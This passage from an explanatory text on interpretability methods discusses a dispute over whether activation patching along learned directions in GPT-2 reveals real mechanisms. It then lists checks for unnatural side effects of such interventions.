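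Makelov and colleagues accept that the small network allows both descriptions, and that the layer 8 MLP could contain two signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely for two reasons. They could find a misleading direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer learned. They also argue that such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, although most circuits seem to use only a few of these layers.

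Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, and note that a percentage fall in the logit difference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if a model's probability for the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. This objection is weaker here because the original logit difference averaged about 3.5. A fall of 46.7 per cent reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a real change even if it seldom changes the answer.

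Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may fit only an algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for any other fact.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect object task, they got an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. The two groups therefore largely agree about where the position signal is, but disagree about what a researcher can conclude from a successful patch along one direction.

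The diagonal is as useful as the third number for controlling the network, but it is misleading as a guide to what the network ordinarily relies on. If someone tried to stop the small network from copying its input by removing the two neurons that make up the diagonal, the output would still be x. Calling p a representation of x is defensible as long as the explanation also mentions q.

### Checks for side effects

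A researcher can check for these problems in the following order:

1. **Compare the altered activation with natural ones.** Measure its distance from the nearest natural activations, and compare this with the usual distance between natural activations. Distance alone isn't enough. In the small network, the good patch gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 from the nearest natural activation, while the misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.4 away. It is more informative to look for units or directions that are constant on natural inputs and have now changed, such as the second number here. Grant and colleagues also suggest isolating the unnatural part of an altered activation and adding it to other natural activations. If the outputs change, the departure isn't harmless.

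2. **Patch from real inputs.** Use activations from a matched prompt in preference to zeros, noise or amplified values. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because no earlier component can send information around it at the same token. In an MLP layer, the original signal continues through the residual stream while the patch adds a second one.

3. **Vary the strength.** Start below the natural difference between two inputs and increase it gradually. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, and an effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour. Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads in the indirect object circuit gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction with the rest of the network grew roughly in proportion. A single large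 patch can therefore give a misleading idea of what a head contributes after a small change.

4. **Test unrelated outputs and other contexts.** As with steering, a drop in accuracy on unrelated tasks suggests general damage. The example with k shows why the original task also needs testing in varied contexts. Nobody can test every context, so this check can reveal a side effect but can't prove that there is none.

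5. **Confirm the result with a second kind of intervention.** The second one should be likely to fail in a different way. In the small network, erasing the diagonal changes the output from x to 0, which wrongly seems to confirm that the diagonal carries x. Copying both of the numbers that make it up has no effect, and so exposes the problem. Another option is to push the representation in opposite directions. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers altered activations to indicate either that a word was inside such a clause or that it was outside. If one change makes errors more common and the other makes them rarer, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because damage would rarely improve the model's grammar.

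Where possible, the second intervention should include a change to the input, such as swapping the order of the two names, because the resulting activations are then all natural. Editing the input shows how the activations and the output change together when the network runs normally, and a patch meant to reproduce part of that change should be consistent with it. An input edit can't show which component carries the effect.
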